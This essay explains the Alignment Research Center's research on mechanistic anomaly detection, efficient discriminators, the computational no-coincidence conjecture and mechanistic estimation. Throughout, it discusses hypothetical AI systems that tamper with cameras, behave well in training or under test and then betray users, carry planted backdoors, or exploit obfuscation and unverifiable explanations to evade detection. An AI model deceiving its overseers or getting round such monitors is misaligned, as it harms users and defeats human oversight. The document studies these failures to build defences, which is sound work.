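### Who bears the risk when ignorance ends

Some people learn of an attack before others do. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US government bodies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. The claim that nobody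 knows an attack had become false for some systems, and users could not tell which.

Those users bear the risk, and for encryption the risk extends to messages they have already sent. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An attack discovered in 2030 can expose a message sent in 2020. But a new method for finding collisions mostly threatens later signatures, because a fraudster has to prepare both documents before the victim signs. HAWK did no such harm, because nobody had deployed it.

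With a detector, the danger comes before the discovery. Suppose a developer releases a model because a theorem guarantees that a detector for deception exists. If the model is deceptive, the people it affects are exposed from the first day until someone finds the detector and runs it. The result may show that the release was a mistake, but it can't undo what the model has done. The developer will already have earned income from the early release, and most of the people who carried the risk will have had no part in the decision.

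## Telling apart two reasons for the same model output

A mechanism is the internal reason a computation produced a given output. A discriminator is an algorithm that identifies which of two mechanisms produced an output. In late 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed a method that relies on discriminators to detect tampering and deception. He then asked whether an efficient discriminator always exists when two mechanisms are clearly different. A positive answer would guarantee that a whole class of detectors exists.

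### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the wider problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and we use its predictions to choose actions meant to keep the diamond safe. But the predicted images look the same whether the diamond stays in place or someone feeds the cameras a fake picture. If faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for actions whose predicted images show the diamond will tend to find actions that fake the picture.

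The proposed solution, mechanistic anomaly detection, has three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those situations. It might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each video frame resembles the one before.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

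Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a replica between two frames. The frames still match, but the explanation that the arrangement of atoms was stable no longer applies. They match only because the robber copied the original.

This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It can therefore flag an input that looks normal, and it should not flag a strange input that the model handles in the usual way. The method also needs no examples of tampering, which matters because nobody can list in advance all the ways to fool a camera.

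Christiano hoped that the same method would catch deception. He imagined a model whose goal is to produce paperclips. It predicts videos accurately during training because it has inferred that its survival depends on doing so. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both behaviours, but its answers vary with its beliefs about the world during training and with its strategy afterwards. An alarm would let developers shut the model down and retrain it, although that may be too late if a single action can cause a catastrophe.

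Step 3 can work only if an efficient discriminator exists. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano says its absence would be "an even deeper problem than ELK". Without one, we couldn't train a model to tell "safe" situations from "tampered" ones, even with perfect labels for any number of complicated situations, because there would be no efficient algorithm for training to find.

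### A test that 561 passes

Christiano's best candidate for a pair of mechanisms that are hard to tell apart comes from primality testing. A number n passes the Fermat test for a smaller number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Repeated squaring makes the test fast, with fewer than 2,700 multiplications for a 400-digit number. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime passes for every a.

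Most composite numbers fail within a few values of a. With a = 2, the number 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8, not 2, when divided by 15. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168. But 561 passes for every a, even though it is composite (3 × 11 × 17).

This follows from Fermat's theorem. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and so does a raised to any multiple of p − 1. When p is 3, 11 or 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, each of which divides 560. Therefore a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by each of the three primes that doesn't divide a. So a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

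Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. There are only 646 of them below a billion, compared with about 51 million primes. Someone who tried the Fermat test on random numbers could come up with the idea of a prime to explain why some pass, and would almost never find an exception.

In ARC's analogy, a prime corresponds to a diamond that is really safe, passing the Fermat test corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. The test can mislead a search for a prime that also meets another condition, because that condition may be rarer among primes than among Carmichael numbers. In an extreme case, the search is restricted to numbers of the form (6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1), where k is a positive whole number, and none of these is prime. But k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729, a Carmichael number, so the search would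 stop there and report a prime. Christiano expects a similar problem with AI. He thinks that as keeping people safe gets harder, actions that only make them look safe will eventually outnumber actions that work.

### The discriminator that number theory supplied

The Miller–Rabin test, which uses nearly the same calculation, does separate primes from Carmichael numbers. For 561, it factors 560 as 16 × 35, finds the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 561, and then squares repeatedly, taking the remainder each time. The results are 263, 166, 67 and 1.

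67² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n, because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the two factors. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is composite.

The number 67 can also be used to factor 561. Since 561 divides 66 × 68 but divides neither 66 nor 68, it must share a factor with each. Euclid's algorithm finds these shared factors, 33 and 17, whose product is 561. Computational Complexity's *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025) points out that Miller–Rabin can find factors of Carmichael numbers, which all the AI models its author tried seemed to miss. *Primality Tests*, notes hosted at Stanford, concludes that these numbers are always easy to factor. The discriminator can therefore give factors as a certificate when it answers "Carmichael".

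Another distinguishing test uses algebra. If n is prime, every coefficient in the expansion of (1 + X)ⁿ except the first and last is a multiple of n. For 561 this fails at X³, whose coefficient, 29,269,240, leaves remainder 187 when divided by 561. Writing out the expansion would take far too long for a 400-digit number, so the randomised version of the Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena test replaces Xʳ with 1 for some small number r, which leaves only r coefficients to track. The simpler Fermat test would still catch most composite numbers, but this one also catches Carmichael numbers with high probability.

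An efficient discriminator between primes and Carmichael numbers exists, but finding it required specific facts about numbers. Mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem from 1640 but had no fast test that reliably excluded Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. ARC knows of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into either of the better tests.

Christiano has described a possible automatic method. A program would take the Fermat test, an explanation of why numbers pass it, and a piece of advice shorter than the test and explanation together, and return a correct primality test. The advice might be a list of which parts of the calculation to randomise. If the advice is short, that would suggest a search could find the better test about as quickly as it could find the Fermat test. This would still not be certain, because gradient descent, the usual training method, can find some short programs much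 more easily than others. Christiano calls finding such a method "a tall order", since the method would have to reproduce a discovery of the 1970s without using any facts about numbers.

### Is there always a discriminator?

Other examples look more encouraging. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, some with minus signs, and it can be zero for two reasons. In the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), it is 1 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, because the two products happen to cancel. In the table with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), it is zero because every product contains a zero. We can tell the cases apart by replacing each nonzero entry with a new random number and recalculating. The first determinant will almost certainly become nonzero, while the second will stay zero. This discriminator is the original calculation with some parts randomised, which is the kind of general recipe Christiano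 would like for the Fermat test.

When Christiano wrote about the question, every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he knew of had a known efficient discriminator. He didn't regard this as strong evidence that one always exists, because a claim about all computations would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and claims that broad are usually false. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

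It is also hard to recognise a counterexample without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Primes and Carmichael numbers may not pass the Fermat test by distinct mechanisms at all. A number n greater than 1 passes the test for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself, and the Carmichael number 561 meets it by coincidence. These could be two mechanisms, or one mechanism with a simple case and a complicated case. A definition loose enough to treat them as one mechanism would remove the difficult example, but it might also fail to distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture of one.

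If a model's predictions involved tampering that no efficient algorithm could recognise, the model itself would, in some sense, be unable to distinguish accurate camera images from faked ones. This might be called ignorance rather than misalignment, but ARC replies that the result would be just as bad, because a system that selects actions by their predicted images would still choose tampering and carry it out competently.

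ARC considered three ways to manage without a general discriminator. First, developers could make sensors so secure that tampering is harder than doing the task properly. Christiano finds this frightening in the long term, because the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power would prevent them. Second, sensors might only need to be secure enough that nobody could corrupt them by accident. Researchers would then have to show that any system that tampers on purpose contains enough information to detect the tampering. Third, researchers could define what it means for a model to understand what it predicts, and monitor whether it does.

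### Obfuscated programs

Obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. The form cryptographers study most is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, an indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites them so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two a rewritten program came from. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, notes that most cryptographers believe this is possible.

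A program that opens a door when someone enters either a code from the staff list or the manufacturer's master code has two mechanisms for the same output. A discriminator can tell them apart in one step by comparing the entered code with the master code. This discriminator exists whether or not anyone obfuscates the program.

We can't efficiently derive the discriminator from the obfuscated program alone. Suppose a second program stores the master code as one more entry on the staff list. Both programs open the door for exactly the same codes, and we can pad the shorter one to make their lengths equal. A procedure that built correct discriminators from obfuscated code would single out the master code in the first program but not in the second, so it could be used to tell the two apart. A secure obfuscator makes that impossible for any efficient procedure.

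Christiano uses an abstract version of this example, an obfuscated circuit that computes "A or B". He doesn't think it violates his principle, because the principle says only that an efficient discriminator exists. He was also interested in a stronger principle, that there is always a discriminator at most about as long as the circuit. The example is consistent with that too, because the obfuscated circuit has to contain the secret material that hides its workings, which the discriminator doesn't have to contain.

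The door programs also show how hard it is to define a mechanism. After obfuscation, no efficient observer can tell them apart, although in the original code one has two mechanisms and the other has one. A definition based on the original code can't be applied to a model whose original code nobody has.

### Benton's objection and Christiano's reply

Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" can mean either (a) that each model has an efficient discriminator or (b) that one efficient procedure produces a discriminator for any model.

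Benton argued that safety work needs a procedure for constructing discriminators, because we can know that each model has one without knowing how to construct it. For example, we have a discriminator for the Fermat primality test, but no general procedure that would have produced it. Benton also thought that some pairs of mechanisms probably have no efficient discriminator. But unless one exists for sensor tampering, there seems to be little hope of aligning an AI system that might tamper. He therefore suggested looking for what makes sensor tampering different from the general case.

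Christiano agreed that no procedure could work for every model, because of the obfuscated circuit. He proposed a weaker version in which the procedure also receives an advice string that is no harder to learn than the model itself, though he said this wording wasn't exactly right. The obfuscated circuit is then no longer a problem, because whoever makes one starts with the plain version. A training process that can find the obfuscated circuit should therefore also be able to find the information needed to undo the obfuscation.

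This condition makes the advice very different from the advice in Adleman's theorem, which only has to exist. The condition is closer to Bernstein and Lange's requirement that people be able to find an attack with a feasible amount of computation. But the argument helps only those who can run the second search while they train the model. Someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted developer has neither the plain version nor the advice. Winer says ARC wants to watch a model's training and record its structure as it forms because of the threat of obfuscation.

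Christiano gave three reasons for working first on whether discriminators exist at all. Doubt about their existence was the main reason to think the version with advice might fail. An argument that they always exist would probably contain hints about how to find them. If they don't always exist, it should be possible to find a case where none exists. He had also written that failing to discriminate would be a bigger problem than failing to find explanations.

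This is a sensible order for research, but it doesn't answer Benton's objection, because a proof that discriminators exist might contain no method for finding them. Christiano said he was still worried about the step from existence to the version with advice, and his example was still the Fermat test.

### What counts as the normal reason

The plan also needs a definition of "for the normal reason" that gives few false alarms. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) introduces a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Matolcsi imagines that a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond and the AI system defends it with its own swarm. If the training examples contained no such robots, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in training, although nothing bad has happened. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary will count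 this case as normal and camera tampering as abnormal. An ARC researcher who replied to the series in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false alarms among the objections that seemed most serious.

ARC's proposed answer was that tampering is fragile. Suppose an AI system plans to fake the pictures from two cameras. If we delete half the plan and predict the result, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty stand. If we delete half of an honest plan, the robber may take the diamond, but both cameras will then show that it is gone. A contradiction between the cameras would therefore indicate tampering.

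Matolcsi found cases where this fails in each direction. If the AI system hires people to fake the pictures, half of the plan may fail completely without producing a contradiction, so the tampering goes undetected. If a robber attacks the cameras while an honest system defends them, deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras showing a fake, which causes a false alarm.

A deceptive model might behave well in training and later betray its users for the same reason, to gain power. A broad definition of the normal reason would then include the betrayal, but a narrow one would flag many harmless actions.

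There has been little progress on these questions. In June 2026 Winer described anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plans that was mostly "on the back burner". He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. He was speaking for himself, and said that many of his colleagues remained optimistic. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still believes that explanations will help to judge a model's behaviour by its causes. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

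The existence question for mechanisms in general therefore differs from the theorems about graphs and codes, because it does not yet have an exact statement to prove. Robertson and Seymour had such a statement and proved it, though their proof left the algorithm unknown.

### A detector without a theorem

Other researchers have built anomaly detectors without waiting for a definition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that starts with a trained network and a small set of trusted inputs. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the network's error on each input changes. If the network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, its errors on them should tend to rise and fall together. The right answer for a new input is unknown, so the method measures error against the network's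 original output. It flags the input if this error correlates only weakly with the errors on the trusted inputs.

The tests mostly used backdoors that researchers had planted, because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive naturally. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a defence rating across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked an input with the trigger as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, for several kinds of backdoor. It also worked on models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal activity.

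Keenan and colleagues explain the success by noting that some changes to a network's weights strongly affect its normal behaviour, while others barely affect it. A backdoor that interfered with normal behaviour would show up in ordinary testing, so a hidden one has to depend mostly on changes that barely affect that behaviour. Its errors will then follow a different pattern from those on trusted inputs.

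This argument fits a planted backdoor better than it fits Christiano's paperclip model, where the same planning produces both honest and false predictions. Weight changes that disrupt that planning could affect both together, and the correlation would then stay high when the model began to deceive. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests more natural tests that could help show whether such methods extend beyond backdoors. For instance, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model hasn't learned the fact or because it represents the character as not knowing it. Researchers could collect many examples of one case and test whether a detector recognises the other.

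## The conjecture that neural networks have explanations, and the attempt to find them

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal description of a neural network's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's behaviour. It may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC's plans depend on the claims that anything surprising a trained network does has such an explanation, and that researchers can find it using about as much computation as it took to train the network. ARC has a precise conjecture about circuits for the first claim, and a plausibility argument and a proved result about untrained networks for the second.

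### Coincidences and reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians have long believed, without a proof, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would expect someone to explain why, even if the explanation fell short of a proof.

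The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, gives a formal version of this idea for reversible circuits. A circuit is reversible if every gate can be undone, so the circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n-bit inputs and outputs. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

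There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so. The chance that none does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2^(2n), which is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns a string ending in zeros into one ending in ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests random circuits with n² layers, each containing n gates that act on three bits. When n is 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, and each has a chance of about 10^(−455,000) of having the property, so we shouldn't expect even one to have it by luck. Any circuit with the property presumably has it because of some structure, and the conjecture is that a short string can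 always express that structure.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

The advice in Adleman's theorem depends only on the length of the input, but here each circuit can have its own advice. The conjecture doesn't specify V or a way to find π for a given circuit once we have V, so a proof of it could leave both V and π unknown.

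ARC discarded two simpler versions of the conjecture. The first was about circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could handle nearly all random circuits without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising. The second version was about circuits that never output a string of zeros. This is hard to check by trying inputs, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. The third version avoids both problems by using reversible circuits, since random reversible circuits seem to behave like random rearrangements.

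### What the 99% clause gives up

The second condition allows V to accept up to 1% of random circuits, almost all of which lack property P. If V could accept only circuits with P, an accepted π would prove that C has P, and NP would equal coNP.

To see why, take any logical formula F with n variables. Build a circuit that reads three strings x, y and z, each of n bits. It leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies F. The circuit is reversible, because running it twice restores the input. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when x satisfies F. So the circuit has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable, and a short certificate that the circuit has P would also be a short certificate that F is unsatisfiable.

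The allowance lets V accept every circuit that visibly has this form, whether or not F is satisfiable, because random circuits almost never have it. In fact, unless NP = coNP, any verifier that meets the two conditions must accept some circuits of this form whose formula is satisfiable. If exactly one x satisfies F, the circuit does what it should on all but one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in zeros, much like a model with a secret trigger. So even if the conjecture is true and someone finds V, its acceptance of a circuit will not show that the circuit has no planted trigger.

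The Alignment Research Center's post gives an example in which nothing is deliberately concealed. A circuit passes the first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no discernible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits are relevant, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property. Because the unchanged bits are the only structure anyone can point to, V will presumably accept the other 63% too. An accepted explanation is thus a reason to think the property plausible, even though in this example the property is more likely to be absent.

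The conjecture may be impossible to prove or disprove. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because every circuit with the property then has a short certificate, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

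### Replacing the circuits with random networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, meaning that its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that this depends on the activation function, the fixed rule each unit applies to its total input. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

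A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0, so its average is above zero. Two unrelated inputs to a random ReLU network have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. If we subtract a constant from ReLU to make its average zero, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and a correlation of 0.1 falls to about 0.076 after one layer and continues to shrink. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, also has an average of zero.

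Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

The wording of this version seems to need correcting. Any one input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect one such input among the 2ⁿ. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, so V can't accept every network with this property while rejecting 99% of random networks. Checking only the first n/2 outputs would fix this, since the expected number of such inputs would rise to 2^(n/2). ARC had warned that its own statement might also turn out false for reasons unrelated to explanations, and it isn't committed to the exact wording.

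A second difficulty is that Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width, while for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Networks may have to be exponentially wide to match that.

In their view, if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. The second inference looks weaker than the first because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. A few contrived circuits of each size with no short explanation would make it false, and training might never produce anything like them.

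### Matching random sampling

A verifier outputs yes or no, but ARC mainly wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. The usual way to estimate this is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, which works poorly when they are rare. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs.

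ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's structure in this way. The term has no formal definition, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, we have no information about its structure, and our initial estimate of its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and it outputs 1 each time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so its estimate of the average would be 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't give the right answer until it is given that explanation.

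This rule is deliberately strict to guard against deception. A model that behaves well on every test because it recognises tests would pass an evaluation based on sampling, but not one based on an estimator that gives no credit for unexplained good behaviour.

ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its main form, the network M reads two inputs, a question c and a random input x, and we want the average output over x for a given c. The order of the quantifiers matters:

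1. For every architecture M (the design of a network without its weights), there is an estimator G such that,
2. for every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π, longer than θ by at most a constant factor, such that,
3. for every number of samples m, G is mechanistic, takes at most a constant factor longer than m runs of the network, and has a mean squared error, over random questions c, no larger than that of averaging m samples.

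The first version of ARC's conjecture was trivial because it had no question c. The explanation π could state the network's average output, and G could print it. Similarly, for any single model, either a program that always answers "deceptive" or one that always answers "not deceptive" is a perfect deception detector. Once c is included, storing the answers directly would require π to contain a table with an entry for each possible c, which would be far longer than θ unless c is very short. The error only has to be small on average over c, because a particular c could encode an arbitrary program that π has no information about.

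In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose only ten bits of a network's input affect its output, and the outputs for their 1,024 settings look like coin flips. An explanation can show that the other bits don't matter, but G still has to try the 1,024 settings one by one. If G has time for only 512, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because training puts a lot of structure into them.

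In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that also gives a practical measure of success. Interpretability researchers often don't agree on how to tell whether an explanation is good enough. By ARC's standard, an explanation is good enough if it lets an algorithm predict the network's behaviour at least as accurately as repeatedly running the network would with the same amount of computation.

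### Building the explanation during training

The principle still guarantees only that π exists. ARC concedes that "on its face the statement is not very useful", since knowing that an adequate explanation exists may be of little use if nobody can find it. In response, ARC proposes a second version, which it calls "train and explain".

A training algorithm T starts from a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces the weights θ. The new version of the conjecture is that every such T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, produces π, and needs at most a constant factor more time than T. Given π, the estimator has to match sampling on average over both random seeds and random questions. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as structure appears in the weights. If E takes as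 long as T, training a model with an explanation takes twice as long, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

"Train and explain" is a much more useful existence claim than the main version. The main version resembles statement (a) about detectors, since each network has its own explanation but there may be no method of finding it. "Train and explain" resembles statement (b), since one procedure, E, works for all the networks that a given training method can produce. But a nonconstructive proof would show only that E exists, not what it is, so developers would still have nothing to run. Statement (c) requires someone to write E for the training method that developers actually use.

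The guarantee also applies only to the average over training runs. If the average squared error over all runs is no larger than that of sampling, then at most one run in 100 can have a squared error more than 100 times that of sampling. A developer who trains one model can't tell from the theorem whether its error is that large.

The procedure has to start when training starts. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised its plans for anomaly detection, asks what happens if a company says it no longer trains models from scratch and only refines a base model from an earlier year. He believed ARC's answer in 2025 was that this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

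### Why finding an explanation might be affordable

Christiano argued in 2022 that explanations can be found. Once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a way to score candidates, he argues, finding one becomes a well-defined search problem that a computer can work on. The simplest hope is that the explanation is no larger than the model. Then an exhaustive search for the explanation takes no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. If the search instead improves the model by small changes, then at each step, updating a good explanation of the current model must take a change no larger than the change to the model.

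The Alignment Research Center gives the Game of Life as a counterexample to this simple hope. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of a regularity in the game may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. In principle, there is no limit to how much larger than the rules an explanation can be.

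The reply uses a glider, a small pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Suppose someone fills a large grid at random, runs the game, and notices that activity in one place tends to be followed by activity in another. Gliders that travel between the two places explain the correlation. But they can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often arise from random cells. So a search for patterns in random cells should also find gliders if it uses as much computation as the simulation. The explanation is larger than the game's rules, but finding it takes no more computation than running the simulation.

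This works for structures that appear often by chance. But a trained network also contains structures that would almost never appear by chance. For those, the argument must rely on the step-by-step version, in which each small change to the model needs only a small change to the explanation. Christiano found this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but he wrote in 2022 that there was no strong argument for it in the worst case.

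*Returning to ARC* adds an argument from history. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Developers now use gradient descent to find far more complex behaviour, so it may be possible to use gradient descent to explain that behaviour too.

The history of mathematics gives mixed support to the claim that explaining why something works takes little more work than finding it. In the case of the Lovász local lemma, anyone could have run a simple loop 34 years before there was an explanation of why it works. An explanation of a dangerous behaviour that came even one year after the behaviour would be too late to influence training.

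### Advice that nobody can check

Unlike the certificates of a certifying algorithm, ARC's explanations don't have to be checkable. The estimator may take π at its word.

One reason is that a solution to "train and explain" would guarantee accuracy for whatever E produces. Another is that some true explanations have no short proof. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. Those weights have no special structure and won by chance. E has access to the search and can report that the weights are an extreme case, but the estimator has no quick way to confirm it. If the estimator had to be robust to false reports of this kind, ARC calculates that its running time might increase by a factor of the length of θ. For a network with a billion weights, that would make it about a billion times slower, which ARC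 doesn't expect to be practical.

This is reasonable for developers who run E themselves, but it is a serious limitation for a regulator or customer who receives a finished model and explanation, because a false π could make a dangerous model look safe. They would have to watch the training run, repeat it from the same seed, or trust the developer.

### What ARC can do for random networks

The main result so far is the algorithm mentioned earlier for estimating the mean output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obtain the estimate without running the network. The algorithm needs no explanation π, because random weights have no structure to point out.

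For a single unit the calculation is exact. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 times one input plus 4 times another, and each input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total is then normally distributed with standard deviation 5, and the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers the totals are only approximately normal, and the units' outputs are correlated because they depend on the same inputs. The algorithm therefore carries forward a list of summary statistics called cumulants:

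1. It starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At each layer of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each activation function, it replaces the function with a polynomial approximation and estimates the cumulants of the result.
4. At the output, it reads off the mean.

First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When Wu and colleagues removed two technical refinements from the algorithm, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

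For networks of any fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm has been proved to be faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width n. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the permitted squared error is no larger than about 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. To get the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. The advantage depends strongly on depth. With two hidden layers it was a factor of around 1,000, but with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that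 these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network to output whether a value exceeded 3, so the average output is the small probability that it does. For any probability below 1/N, an estimate from N samples is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. It beat every method they compared it with down to probabilities of about one in 57 million.

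If similar estimates were possible for advanced models, developers could train directly against the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if none ever occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a very small scale, teaching a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with sixteen. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins.

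### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a method that updates the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

The existing algorithm works because a wide random network's activity is nearly normally distributed, so a few low-order cumulants describe it well. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a lot, and there are far too many to track. The advice would have to identify the important ones. As an extreme example, a planted trigger that fires on one input in a trillion hardly changes any low-order statistic, so an estimator that ignored high-order cumulants would probably miss it.

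ARC's most advanced attempt at a trained network deals with one that has a very wide hidden layer and trains only the last set of weights. In 2025 ARC reported that the advice can hold the statistics the estimator needs and that E could probably learn them during training. ARC had not yet found a fast enough way to combine these statistics, except when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

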